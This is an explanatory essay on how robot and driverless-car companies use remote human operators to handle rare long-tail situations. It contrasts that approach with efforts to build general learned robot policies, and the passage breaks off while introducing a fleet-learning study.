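# Why robot companies use human operators to handle the long tail of real-world situations

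## What the long tail is and how remote help works

Robots that work on public roads or in shops and homes run into situations that nobody prepared their software for. Most companies that deploy them employ people to help remotely when this happens. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that supplies most of the vocabulary of automated driving, gives a simple example. A driverless car detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over, and stops. A person in a remote centre looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to carry on.

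The bag is an *edge case*, a situation that the robot's software was not ready for. Engineers could easily teach the car to handle bags, but there are also mattresses, film crews, flooded underpasses and police officers who wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road. The *long tail* is all the kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what a robot meets. The name comes from the shape of a graph. If you order the kinds of situation from most to least common and plot how often each occurs, the curve drops steeply and then stays low and flat for a long way.

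Situations that are individually rare can be common as a group. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Together, they would occur about once every 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet an odd situation about once a month, but would need more than 800 years on average to meet a particular kind. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its cars drive over four million miles a week. At this made-up rate, they would meet about 4,000 odd situations a week. The real list also changes. In August 2026, when Waymo's cars were in 15 US cities, The Star reported in *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) that they kept meeting new situations they had no script for.

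The tail is longest in an *unstructured environment*, a place that nobody has arranged to suit the robot, such as a kitchen. In a car factory, by contrast, the robot arm is bolted to the floor and a fixture holds every door at the same angle. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) mentions stuck bolts, spoiled food and children running in as surprises that force a robot to change its plan halfway through a job. Companies limit their exposure to such surprises by setting *operating conditions* (in driving, the "operational design domain"), which are the places, weather, speeds and tasks for which they or a regulator approve the robot. These limits can keep a car off the road when it snows, but they do little about the empty bag, which can turn up on any approved street in dry weather.

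The software that has to cope with all this is increasingly a *learned policy*, a program trained on data to turn what the robot senses into actions. Engineers train policies in two main ways, which they often combine. In the first, they record people doing the task, storing what the sensors picked up at each moment with what the person did. A training program then gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers in the policy until the policy's output for each recorded moment is close to the person's action. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error, often in a simulator where crashes do no damage. Engineers score each attempt, perhaps with points for progress and a large penalty for a collision, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring actions more likely. Neither method gives the policy direct practice with a situation that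 the recordings lack and nobody thought to simulate. A good policy may still handle it correctly by applying what it learned from similar cases, and much of the debate about operators concerns how often that happens.

Robots vary in how much they rely on learning, and a purely learned robot is at one end of that range. Deployed robots combine learned parts with hand-written rules, maps and human help. SAE International, for instance, describes a highway system that requires visible lane lines but can get through a short stretch of faded ones by using a digital map and following the car ahead.

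The division of work between people and software also changes over time. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car would sometimes ask a person to confirm this first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in confirmation requests caused delays that added to the traffic jams. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional outages. The four-way-stop rule stayed the same, but the software could apply it more often without asking a person.

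### The forms of human help

An *operator* is a person who helps a robot from a distance, though companies use other titles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked self-driving companies how they organise this work. The driverless truck company Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox sent their own letters. Zoox calls its operators "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional wrote that it does not use remote assistance operators, but it described "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who do much the same job.

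The simplest help an operator can give is to answer a question, such as whether an object is a bag or a rock. Waymo's operators do this when they check whether a passenger has left the car and whether the seat is clean. The operator supplies the fact and the robot decides what to do with it.

Approving a plan requires slightly more from the operator. The robot proposes an action, and the operator approves or refuses it. At May Mobility, operators can approve a driving choice that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle's software must validate the choice again before acting on it.

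An operator who suggests a path does more of the thinking. Motional's letter gives the example of a blocked pick-up area. The car stops and sends its plan, and the operator may propose another, such as making two lane changes in a row to reach the outer lane instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) also lists temporary changes to a car's driving policies and to the zones it may enter among operators' tasks, for example after an emergency closes an area.

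In *remote driving*, also called *teleoperation*, the operator controls the robot's movement directly. Some commands go beyond advice but fall just short of remote driving. For example, Tesla's operators can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed.

When remote help fails, the company sends someone to the car. Waymo has roadside staff who unlock the car, get into the driver's seat and take the passenger to the destination. Sometimes someone else at the scene has to move the car. When a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a police officer got in and drove it out of the way, as Axios reported in *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A person can take over this way only if the car has controls they can use. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, although TechSpot, in *Tesla's Cybercab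 has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026), described a hidden touchscreen joystick that may let people drive it.

Most of this also applies to other machines. An operator might click on the item a warehouse arm should grasp, or take control of the arm. With a delivery robot, the operator might confirm that a crossing is clear, or steer the robot up the kerb.

A *request* is a robot's call for help. An *intervention* is any time an operator changes what the robot would have done. Many requests lead to no intervention, and operators who watch robots continuously can intervene without a request. *Robots per operator* is the number of robots in service for each operator on duty, and much of the cost of remote help depends on it.

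### Advice and driving

SAE International's main distinction is between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip when its own system meets a situation it cannot manage. The system still does all of the driving, including steering, braking, watching the road and carrying out any emergency manoeuvre. An operator who gives the car a new path around unannounced roadworks is still assisting, provided that the car drives the path itself. In remote driving, a person does some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating or gear-shifting in real time, and can overrule the system. SAE International avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

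In practice, remote assistance and remote driving differ in timing. The French ministry, drawing on an industry guide, associates assistance with decisions that take seconds, such as which lane to use or when to overtake, and remote driving with actions that take milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard. If advice arrives two seconds late, the vehicle usually just loses two seconds, but a brake command that late may cause a crash. Under European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, the remote operator may not drive the vehicle.

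The terms for remote help are not settled everywhere. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal on the site GlobalAutoRegs, says a United Nations working group on automated driving could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". It suggests treating the two as the same thing.

A more substantial objection is Koopman's argument, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. He is partly right. When an operator suggests a path, the car can check it against sensor data and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. But when the question is whether a row of cones closes the road, the car has little to check the answer against, because it requested help when its software could not tell. The operator has then in effect made the decision, even though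 the software moves the wheels. The standard's distinction still matters because under remote assistance the software always has to react if a child runs into the road.

### One request, step by step

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the process in a letter of 17 February 2026 in enough detail to follow a single request.

1. The car meets something ambiguous, perhaps a lane that a lorry partly blocks. No operator is watching at this point. Waymo's operators wait in a common pool and do not monitor particular cars.
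2. The car's software sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check.
3. The software keeps control in the meantime. The car drives on or waits, depending on the situation, and the software goes on trying to resolve the question with whatever the sensors pick up.
4. Waymo's system matches the request with a free operator who holds a certificate for that type of task. Collisions and conversations with the police go to a senior group, the Event Response Team.
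5. The operator looks at the scene and replies with a piece of information or a suggested path. On average the reply reaches the car within seconds of the request.
6. The software checks the advice against the road as it now is, and accepts or rejects it. The operator returns to the pool and may next help a different car.

The last step can include a delay. In one case that McNamara cites, an operator suggested a route, but the software waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the operator proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

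If the connection fails, a Waymo car can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. This is a *safe stop*, the state a robot reaches by itself when it cannot continue. For vehicles, SAE International calls this a minimal risk condition. Aurora designs its trucks on the same principle, so a truck whose request goes unanswered will, for example, pull off the freeway. SAE International's definition also covers a car that stops in its lane, which the drivers behind may not consider safe.

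McNamara also wrote that the cars resolve "a vast majority" of requests themselves before an operator answers. If so, the number of requests greatly overstates how much people contribute. The claim is hard to assess because Waymo treats the underlying numbers as a trade secret, and because the share depends on how readily the cars send requests. A car that sends a request whenever it is slightly uncertain will resolve most of them alone, because most are easy. Even if only a few requests need an operator, the service might still be unable to run without one.

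In *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, AutoVision News quoted Koopman as saying that frequent calls for help might make a fleet uneconomic but are not dangerous in themselves. Koopman worries about a car that fails to detect that it is confused and so never calls.

### Direct control as a last resort

Tesla gives its operators more power. Karen Steakley, a policy director at the company, wrote in Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026 that operators may briefly take direct control of a robotaxi as a last step, after every other kind of help has failed. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its own system grants access. (Another passage in the letter requires the car to be stationary.) The software checks the connection quality and the vehicle's state before accepting commands, and it limits the car to 10 mph while the operator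 is in control. Under SAE International's definitions, this is remote driving, even though it is brief and slow.

Steakley's reason for allowing remote driving is that an operator can move a badly placed car at once, without waiting for a Tesla employee or the emergency services to arrive. The Austin ambulance case shows why that might matter. McNamara argues against remote driving partly because a slow connection affects it far more than it affects remote advice. Aurora also argues that because its trucks have no function for remote steering, braking or acceleration, an intruder cannot use one to take control.

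Tesla and Waymo differ less than their public statements suggest. Waymo has built a tool for a car that has stopped on a fast road, in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of traffic. McNamara wrote that nobody had yet used the tool outside training. Waymo does not count it as remote driving, which is defensible because the operator does not steer freely, but it comes close to remote driving. Both companies seem to have concluded that advice alone will sometimes leave a car where it should not be.

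### How an edge case delays deployment

An edge case can set a company back even when it injures nobody. If a shop robot keeps freezing in an aisle and taking up a worker's time, the manager may not renew the contract. Robotaxi companies also have to satisfy regulators. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 in California (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-site incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles still barred the company's cars from freeways, adding a restriction to Waymo's permit rather than withdrawing it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California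 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving in all five areas where it had offered it, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

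## The case for human operators as part of the service

A robot company that waits until its software can handle the long tail may go years without earning anything. Many companies would rather sell their robots now and pay people to handle what the software cannot yet do. Some think human help is a lasting part of a good robot service, much as maintenance is. Others see it as a transitional measure that lets them deploy early, and they expect to need fewer operators per robot as the software improves.

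### The argument

Both camps start from the fact that the customer pays for finished work. A warehouse manager who buys a sorting robot wants the parcels on the right belt before the lorries leave, and has little reason to care whether software or a person decided how to grip each one. Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the Californian humanoid robot company Foundation, thinks the same is true of factories. In *Sankaet Pathak, CEO of Foundation, on why humanoids win in robotics*, he told Asplund that the customer does not want the whole line to stop when the robot's software gets something wrong.

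A robot can succeed nearly every time and still stop the line often. Suppose an arm makes 500 picks in an hour of running and fails on 2% of them, so it stops ten times. If a worker needs three minutes to notice each fault, walk over and clear it, the arm stands idle for half an hour for every hour it runs. If a remote operator can clear each fault in ten seconds, it stands idle for less than two minutes. Only the arm with the remote operator is worth buying, even though the software is equally good in both cases.

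People can often clear faults within seconds. Plus One Robotics, which sells robots for sorting parcels and unloading pallets, reports in its essay *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* that its remote staff respond within two to five seconds and that an intervention stops the robot for five to ten seconds. The company says they can correct more than 98% of the problems without anyone going to the machine. This is plausible, because a person can recognise a torn box without having seen that particular one before.

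Human operators therefore let a company sell a reliable service before its software is reliable. In *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures*, ABI Research analyst George Chowdhury (2025) tells robot makers that their hardware is ready for the market even if their AI is not, and that operators let them earn money from it now. Each time an operator steps in, the robot can also record data on a situation that its software was not ready for. These situations are the hardest for engineers to stage in a laboratory.

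The argument depends on two conditions that its supporters tend to overlook. The robot must notice that it has failed, or someone must be watching. The problem must also be able to wait ten seconds, which rules out catching a glass as it slides off a tray. Chowdhury writes that an operator could step in instantly to save a burning dinner, but this is true only if the operator is already looking at the pan. The case is therefore strongest for robots that do no harm by standing still. The arms in a parcel warehouse are one of the best examples, because a parcel can wait.

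### Help as a lasting part of the product

Plus One's case for permanent human help starts with the variety of things a robot has to handle, which the logistics trade calls its "entitlement". Even if the robot handles only boxes, nobody can list every combination of size, colour, weight, tape and label. No single company controls these combinations, because the manufacturer chooses the box and the shipping company chooses the label. The robot will eventually get a parcel it cannot handle, and Plus One thinks that designing a machine to cope with every such parcel without help would cost too much.

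Plus One backs this with a sample of 60 robots at five customers, where its staff intervened on 3.8 million of 250 million picks, or about one in 66. If all those picks fell within 2023, the year for which the company reports the savings, each robot needed help more than 170 times a day, or every few minutes, even though it worked alone on more than 98% of picks. At five to ten seconds each, the stops add up to about 15 to 30 minutes a day. If remote staff fail to fix 2% of the problems, someone on site still has to visit each robot three or four times a day. These are the company's own numbers, from robots it selected, but they give a useful sense of scale.

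Plus One has heard the charge that the person in the loop is "a crutch" for poor machine learning. It concedes that this is sometimes accurate, but replies that most failures have several causes, and that the learned part of the system is often not to blame. Its example is a suction cup that is wearing out. The arm starts to drop things, and software that knows nothing about worn rubber keeps trying the same grip. An operator may see what is going on and find a way to keep the arm working until someone changes the cup. (A pressure sensor might catch the problem sooner than a person would, so this example partly supports better engineering.)

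The company also says that some inputs are "unlearnable" in the time available for a product. Its robots have handled rubbish from packaging that fell apart, and long strips from paper rolls tangled with the parcels. A robot may work for days without encountering such items, so examples accumulate slowly. Packaging also changes with the seasons, becoming bigger and more colourful towards the end of the year.

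Customers sometimes ask why the software cannot just keep learning while it works. Plus One answers that this kind of software learns by making mistakes, and a busy sorting line is a bad place to make them. There is also always a delay between when a new kind of package first arrives and when the updated software can deal with it, and somebody has to handle the packages that come in between.

This last point deserves more weight than the claim about unlearnable inputs. "Unlearnable" here means that the robot sees too few examples to retrain on before the customer loses patience. A policy already trained on paper elsewhere might handle the tangled strips the first time it encountered them. But as long as manufacturers keep changing their packaging, robots will encounter items they haven't handled before, and the software will fail on some of them, though Plus One's figures are not enough to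 determine how many.

Another objection is that the customer's own workers could attend to stopped robots. Plus One accepts that this is enough when a single robot runs in an enclosed cell with a worker beside it. In a 500,000-square-foot warehouse with dozens of robots, however, walking to a stopped machine takes longer than fixing it. Even with remote staff, the company expects that some faults will always need someone on site to fix them by hand.

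Chowdhury reaches a similar conclusion about humanoids for a different reason. He thinks the gaps in their software "may never fully close", because people expect a general-purpose humanoid to do so many different things, although many companies describe remote control as a temporary way to gather training data. He advises companies to advertise their operators openly as a guarantee of uptime. When Tesla didn't do this at an event in October 2024, the press and other roboticists criticised it for having people control its Optimus humanoids as they served drinks. Chowdhury points out that the robots did serve the drinks. He also says that in any such service, each operator must produce more than an ordinary worker would.

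### Help as a bridge

Pathak agrees that a robot company should design for remote control from the start, but he wants the software to do nearly all the work. In his plan, the robot runs on its learned policy, and an operator steps in when the policy makes a mistake. Foundation then labels the recording as intervention data and trains the next version of the policy on it. The company looks for boring, repetitive factory jobs that people keep quitting, because customers will pay to fill them while the robots collect data.

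He is also one of the clearest critics of going further than this. A company that relied only on remote control would need one operator per robot per shift, or three for a robot that works around the clock. With 10,000 such robots, it would need 30,000 operators, which he calls "a logistical nightmare". If anything, his figure is too low, because a week has 168 hours and staffing one robot continuously takes more than four people who each work 40 hours.

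Pathak's objection applies to companies whose operators carry out whole tasks, but not to Plus One, whose staff attend to each robot for perhaps half an hour a day. It also explains why he says that a robot without autonomy provides no value, whereas the owner of a car without autonomy can still drive it. An operator who works a full shift through a robot spares the customer from finding a local worker but does not save any labour.

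Robot companies may need human operators for a long time. Pathak guessed that it would take about a decade to collect nearly all the data needed for a foundation model, one large policy that can handle many different jobs. The company Foundation is also still small. Koetsier's *Terminator?* describes a plan to grow from dozens of robots to tens of thousands, so Pathak is mostly forecasting how his method will work at scale.

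Weave Robotics' Isaac 0 folds laundry at home and does not move around, so it avoids most of the surprises a walking robot would meet. According to *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics*, a note by the private-company research firm Sacra, remote specialists step in for five to ten seconds when the robot gets stuck. Laundry is a sensible task for this approach because a half-folded shirt can wait for help. Weave sends out weekly software updates, and its profits depend on interventions becoming rarer as it gathers data from real homes. If they do not, each robot it sells adds to the wage bill.

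### Hotels and pavements

Companies were already selling human help for robots around 2019, when Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* described Cognicept Systems, a start-up in Singapore. Cognicept employed 14 operators whom other companies could hire, and made no robots of its own. Its first customer was Savioke, whose Relay robots carried items to guests' rooms. When a Relay got lost or found its way blocked, the software alerted an operator, who looked through the robot's cameras and steered it out of trouble or corrected its position on the map. The robot navigated by itself the rest of the time. Cognicept hoped to cut failure rates, which were around 25% in some cases, to 1%.

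Michael Sayre, Cognicept's chief executive, estimated that it took 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator busy. Savioke had 60 in hotels, so an operator of its own would have been idle at least four-fifths of the time. Cognicept could keep its operators busier by serving several companies, which gave a robot maker a reason to buy the service instead of hiring its own operators.

One of its cases shows how unusual long-tail situations can be. A drunk wedding guest put a Relay robot in the lift and took it to his room to show his friends. The robot produced a string of odd error codes, and the operator worked out what had happened from the video. Steering the robot remotely would not have helped, so the operator told the hotel staff where to find it. Operators may therefore be useful even when they cannot fix a problem remotely, because they can explain it to someone who can.

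Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, liked the idea but noted that a company that hands its robots' problems to outsiders no longer learns directly when and why the robots fail. David Sirkin, a robotics researcher at Stanford, warned that without the incident data the robots might keep getting stuck in the same places. Losing that data matters much more to a company that sees human help as temporary than to one that just wants its robots to keep moving. Sayre said that Cognicept was using the incidents to train software that would try to solve problems before an operator got involved, but much of the learning would then happen at Cognicept rather than at the robot company.

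Starship Technologies, which had 200 delivery robots in service at the time, kept the work in-house, and a spokesman described the operator's job as highly skilled. He said that the robots drove 99% autonomously and that an operator could help when one needed it, but he did not say whether the 99% referred to distance, time or trips. A robot that drove itself for 99% of the distance might still need help on most trips if the remaining 1% were the road crossings.

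### Convenience stores

The Tokyo company Telexistence runs one of the largest services of this kind outside driving. Its robot, TX GHOST, works inside the refrigerated room behind a shop's drinks shelves, moving bottles and cans from a storage rack to the front. Telexistence (2026) announced it would start installing the robot in FamilyMart stores across Japan in January 2027, after trials that began in 2020. The robot can place up to about 1,800 drinks a day. Its software uses the store's sales to select what to restock and does most of the placing. Operators take remote control in situations the company could not fully anticipate, such as when a drink has fallen over on the shelf.

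Many of these operators work in Manila for a company called Astro Robotics. When Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) described the arrangement as a pilot, the company had just over 30 people controlling robots in Japan. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the philippines* quotes a later report by the news site Rest of World, which gives figures of around 60 operators and more than 300 stores. The operators monitor the robots day and night. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to recover it.

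The robots need this help about 4% of the time, and one operator looks after up to 50 of them, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises the same report. If the 4% refers to drinks, a robot working at full capacity would need help about 70 times a day. The 50 is probably a maximum, because sixty people spread evenly over three shifts would have about 15 stores each.

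Telexistence holds the bridge view and has built its business around it. It describes remote control as its way into AI for the physical world, and says that every session adds movement data for training its own general robot model. It expects the robots to need less help from operators as they gain experience. The announcement contains no figures on how far the need for help has fallen in six years of trials, which would have been the most persuasive evidence for that expectation.

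Even if the drinks robots come to need less help, the operators may still have work. Telexistence has also partnered with Seven-Eleven Japan to develop humanoid robots for its shops, and plans to train them on data from the drinks robots. New robots with new tasks will presumably need a lot of help at first. A company that keeps adding tasks could therefore always need operators, even if each task needs them only for a while, and the two camps would then disagree less than they seem to.

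FamilyMart says the system cut daily restocking work by about 70% in the stores that tried it, but some people in the trade are unimpressed. Master Blaster (2026), in *FamilyMart’s “physical AI” robot workers getting chilly reception in Japan*, collected online comments, including one from someone who claimed to have worked with the robot. This person said they still had to fill the rack behind it, putting set numbers of drinks in particular places. They also said the robot often broke down, and each time they had to use an iPad or call someone. Others complained that it was slow, or asked why staff who were already filling one shelf could not fill the other.

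Anonymous comments are weak evidence about how often the robot fails, but they raise a fair question about what counts as finished work. The Manila operators can recover a fallen can, but they do not unpack the delivery, and shop staff may still have to deal with some of the breakdowns. It should soon be easier to judge how store owners receive the robot. Master Blaster reported that the robot would go to every FamilyMart in Japan, but the chain's press office later said that it would go to stores that want it, according to J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026).

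### Homes

The company 1X relies more heavily on operators. Its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent, and 1X advertises it for chores such as folding laundry and tidying. When the company began taking orders, it said NEO would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. According to The Robot Report, the owner can book a 1X operator to guide NEO through a chore it has not been trained to do. The session gets the chore done and gives the company a recording to train on.

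It is less clear what NEO can do without an operator. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. The Wall Street Journal tried the robot around the time orders opened and saw it do nothing autonomously, according to a summary in Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*.

After production began at a factory in Hayward, California, 1X planned to deliver NEO to its first private customers by the end of 2026, heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported. In July, Mielnik (2026) gave the same date in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* and expected operators to control the robot at first. In late October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described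 NEO as on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear how many customers, if any, had received one by then.

The idea that customers care only about finished work holds less well in homes, because many people would mind who is looking around their bedroom, even if a warehouse manager may not mind who is looking at parcels. 1X has responded with zones that the robot will not enter and an option to blur the faces of people it meets. These measures limit what operators see, but operators still have to see the belongings they handle, such as laundry.

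Pathak's objection to full-time remote control also applies to NEO more than to any other robot here. An operator who folds a whole basket of washing remotely spends at least as much time on it as they would in the room, and probably more. This can work for a few early customers whose chores also provide training data, but it would be hard to offer to tens of thousands of households.

1X does not plan to depend on operators indefinitely. Its press release *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, carried by AAP, presents a "world model", software that simulates how a task should go before NEO carries it out. The company says that NEO used it to iron a shirt and open a sliding door with no earlier examples of those tasks in its data, and that the robot can now gather its own training data instead of relying on data that operators collect. A demonstration video chosen by the company cannot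 show how often such attempts fail in an ordinary home.

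## The case for learned policies without routine human help

1X's world model is one approach based on the idea that a robot with broad enough training can handle situations nobody trained it for. If that is right, most of the requests that operators answer today would stop. A company might keep a few people for emergencies, as a lift manufacturer does, but would not need someone on duty for every few dozen robots.

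Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, has argued for this approach. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) complained that most robots are pre-programmed or teleoperated for "narrow, repetitive task sequences" and cannot adapt to unpredictable places. Parada proposes building a general-purpose intelligence that can run many kinds of robot, instead of automating one task at a time. Physical Intelligence, Figure, Generalist AI and Tesla are also training general-purpose policies.

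### How a policy could handle something new

DeepMind uses a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements, rather than a policy trained for one job in one kind of place, such as putting cans on a shelf. Engineers usually start with a model trained on an enormous collection of text and pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots doing many jobs. The model may therefore be able to recognise a mop, and have some information about how people use one, before any robot running it has touched one.

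A learned policy might handle a new case by combining things it has learned separately. Suppose a household robot has to deal with 200 kinds of object in 50 kinds of place, and can handle an object in 20 ways. That makes 200,000 combinations, far too many to record, but only 270 things to learn. A policy that learned each of them and could combine them might manage most of the combinations after practising a small fraction. Many edge cases are new combinations of familiar things, such as a mattress on a motorway.

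This fails when a combination behaves differently from its parts. A wet cardboard box looks much like a dry one, but it may tear when the robot lifts it by the sides. The policy may also fail to connect two things it has learned. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a language model correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the testers added a hint to grip the handles, it lifted the pot cleanly with both hands. Supporters of general models can reasonably expect a better model to use the handles without the hint, but for now this is the kind of advice a remote operator gives.

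General models could also reduce the need for operators by helping robots recover from their mistakes. DeepMind's July 2026 system has one model that plans the job and tracks its progress, and another that controls the movements. If a step fails, the planning model can have the robot try again. A robot that detects a dropped parcel and picks it up does not need an operator to clear the fault, even if it drops as many parcels as before.

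Broad training would also let a company reuse what it has learned when it switches to a different robot. Parada wrote that DeepMind's smaller model, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

This argument concerns only routine help, so someone can accept it and still expect a robot to ask for help occasionally. DeepMind has published a safety test, ASIMOV-Agentic, that scores a model partly on whether it can predict that a task is impossible and request human intervention when it is uncertain.

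### What would count as evidence

In September 2026 Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected the company's language model GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the results after five iterations "astonishingly good". The demonstration shows that a general-purpose language model can do this at least once, which is remarkable, but it does not show how often the model would fail at the same job or whether it could still paint if someone moved the brushes.

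In a useful test, researchers fix the tasks in advance, count every attempt and report what people did to help. To learn about the long tail, they must also include something that the training lacked, and it matters what that is. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish between generalising to new environments, new tasks and new robot bodies. A robot that has learned to fold shirts in one kitchen and then folds them in another has generalised only to a new environment.

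The most convincing evidence would come from a company that kept robots in ordinary service with its customers for a year or so, without narrowing the range of jobs, and published how often an operator intervened. The best results of 2026 come from shorter, more controlled tests.

### From the laboratory to a car factory

DeepMind's results in July were uneven. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running Gemini Robotics 2 picked things up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, but from the floor in only 45.7%. With a more dexterous pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb and 36% of attempts to screw one in. It completed a dustpan task in 32% of attempts. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* also noted that the robots were slow.

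Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the next version in November. DeepMind tried it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reported that success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. Since a 100% increase doubles the success rate, the baseline must have failed at least half the time on some types of task.

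DeepMind also tested the model with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each one in the right container. A separate model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot worked autonomously and succeeded 96% of the time.

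This is a strong result for a humanoid on a real production line, but weaker evidence about the long tail, because a car factory is one of the most orderly places a robot can work, even if the brackets lie loose in their bins. The model also had special preparation. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). The trial therefore shows that engineers can prepare a general model for a new job in weeks, but not that the model can do one without that preparation. Google did not disclose how many attempts the trial included, how long it lasted or how fast the line ran, so outsiders cannot work out how often the robot would have needed help during a shift.

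### Language models as robot controllers

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, comes closer to testing the central claim. The firm had general-purpose language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote during them. The firm then scored each model on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

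A factory would not accept that score. But Astra is a general-purpose model, and five practice episodes are very few compared with the weeks of training behind the Mercedes-Benz result, so it must have already learned much of what it needed for these tasks. Because the room and lighting changed, a model was also unlikely to succeed by repeating memorised movements. But the tests were still variations on ten known tasks, and a simulator leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines, such as worn-out parts.

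The robotics company XDOF has tested the same model on real two-armed robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes the test, Ember-0, in which a model attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. XDOF runs six robot stations side by side and can finish all 480 attempts in a day, while people record dropped objects and collisions. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%, up from GPT-6 Astra's 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks no AI had managed in this test before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt.

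Some of the Ember-0 tasks require the kind of improvisation needed in the long tail. In one, the robot has to pull a towel towards it to bring a soft toy within reach, and in another it has to tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. These tasks are a better test of whether a robot could cope with a surprise than sorting brackets is, but the model failed in more than half of its attempts overall.

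Language models seem to be better at understanding a situation than at handling objects. In RoboColiseum, the simulated competition with the cooking pot, four leading language models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four did worse than a dedicated policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. 新智元 also reported that noisy images and partly blocked lenses lowered the scores of all four models, which would matter for a delivery robot in the rain. Combining the two kinds of model, as DeepMind did at Mercedes-Benz, is therefore sensible. It might help most in odd situations, where a robot first has to work out what is going on.

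### Ninety-six robots learning together

Even a broadly trained policy will make mistakes at first, so it also matters whether robots can correct their mistakes without a person showing them how. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) tested this with up to 96 two-armed AgiBot robots. Their tasks were to put flowers in a vase, fold a T-shirt, plug in a charger and disconnect a phone, screw together part of a stool, and pack a phone and its accessories into a box. Packing the box took two to three minutes, and an early mistake could spoil a later step.

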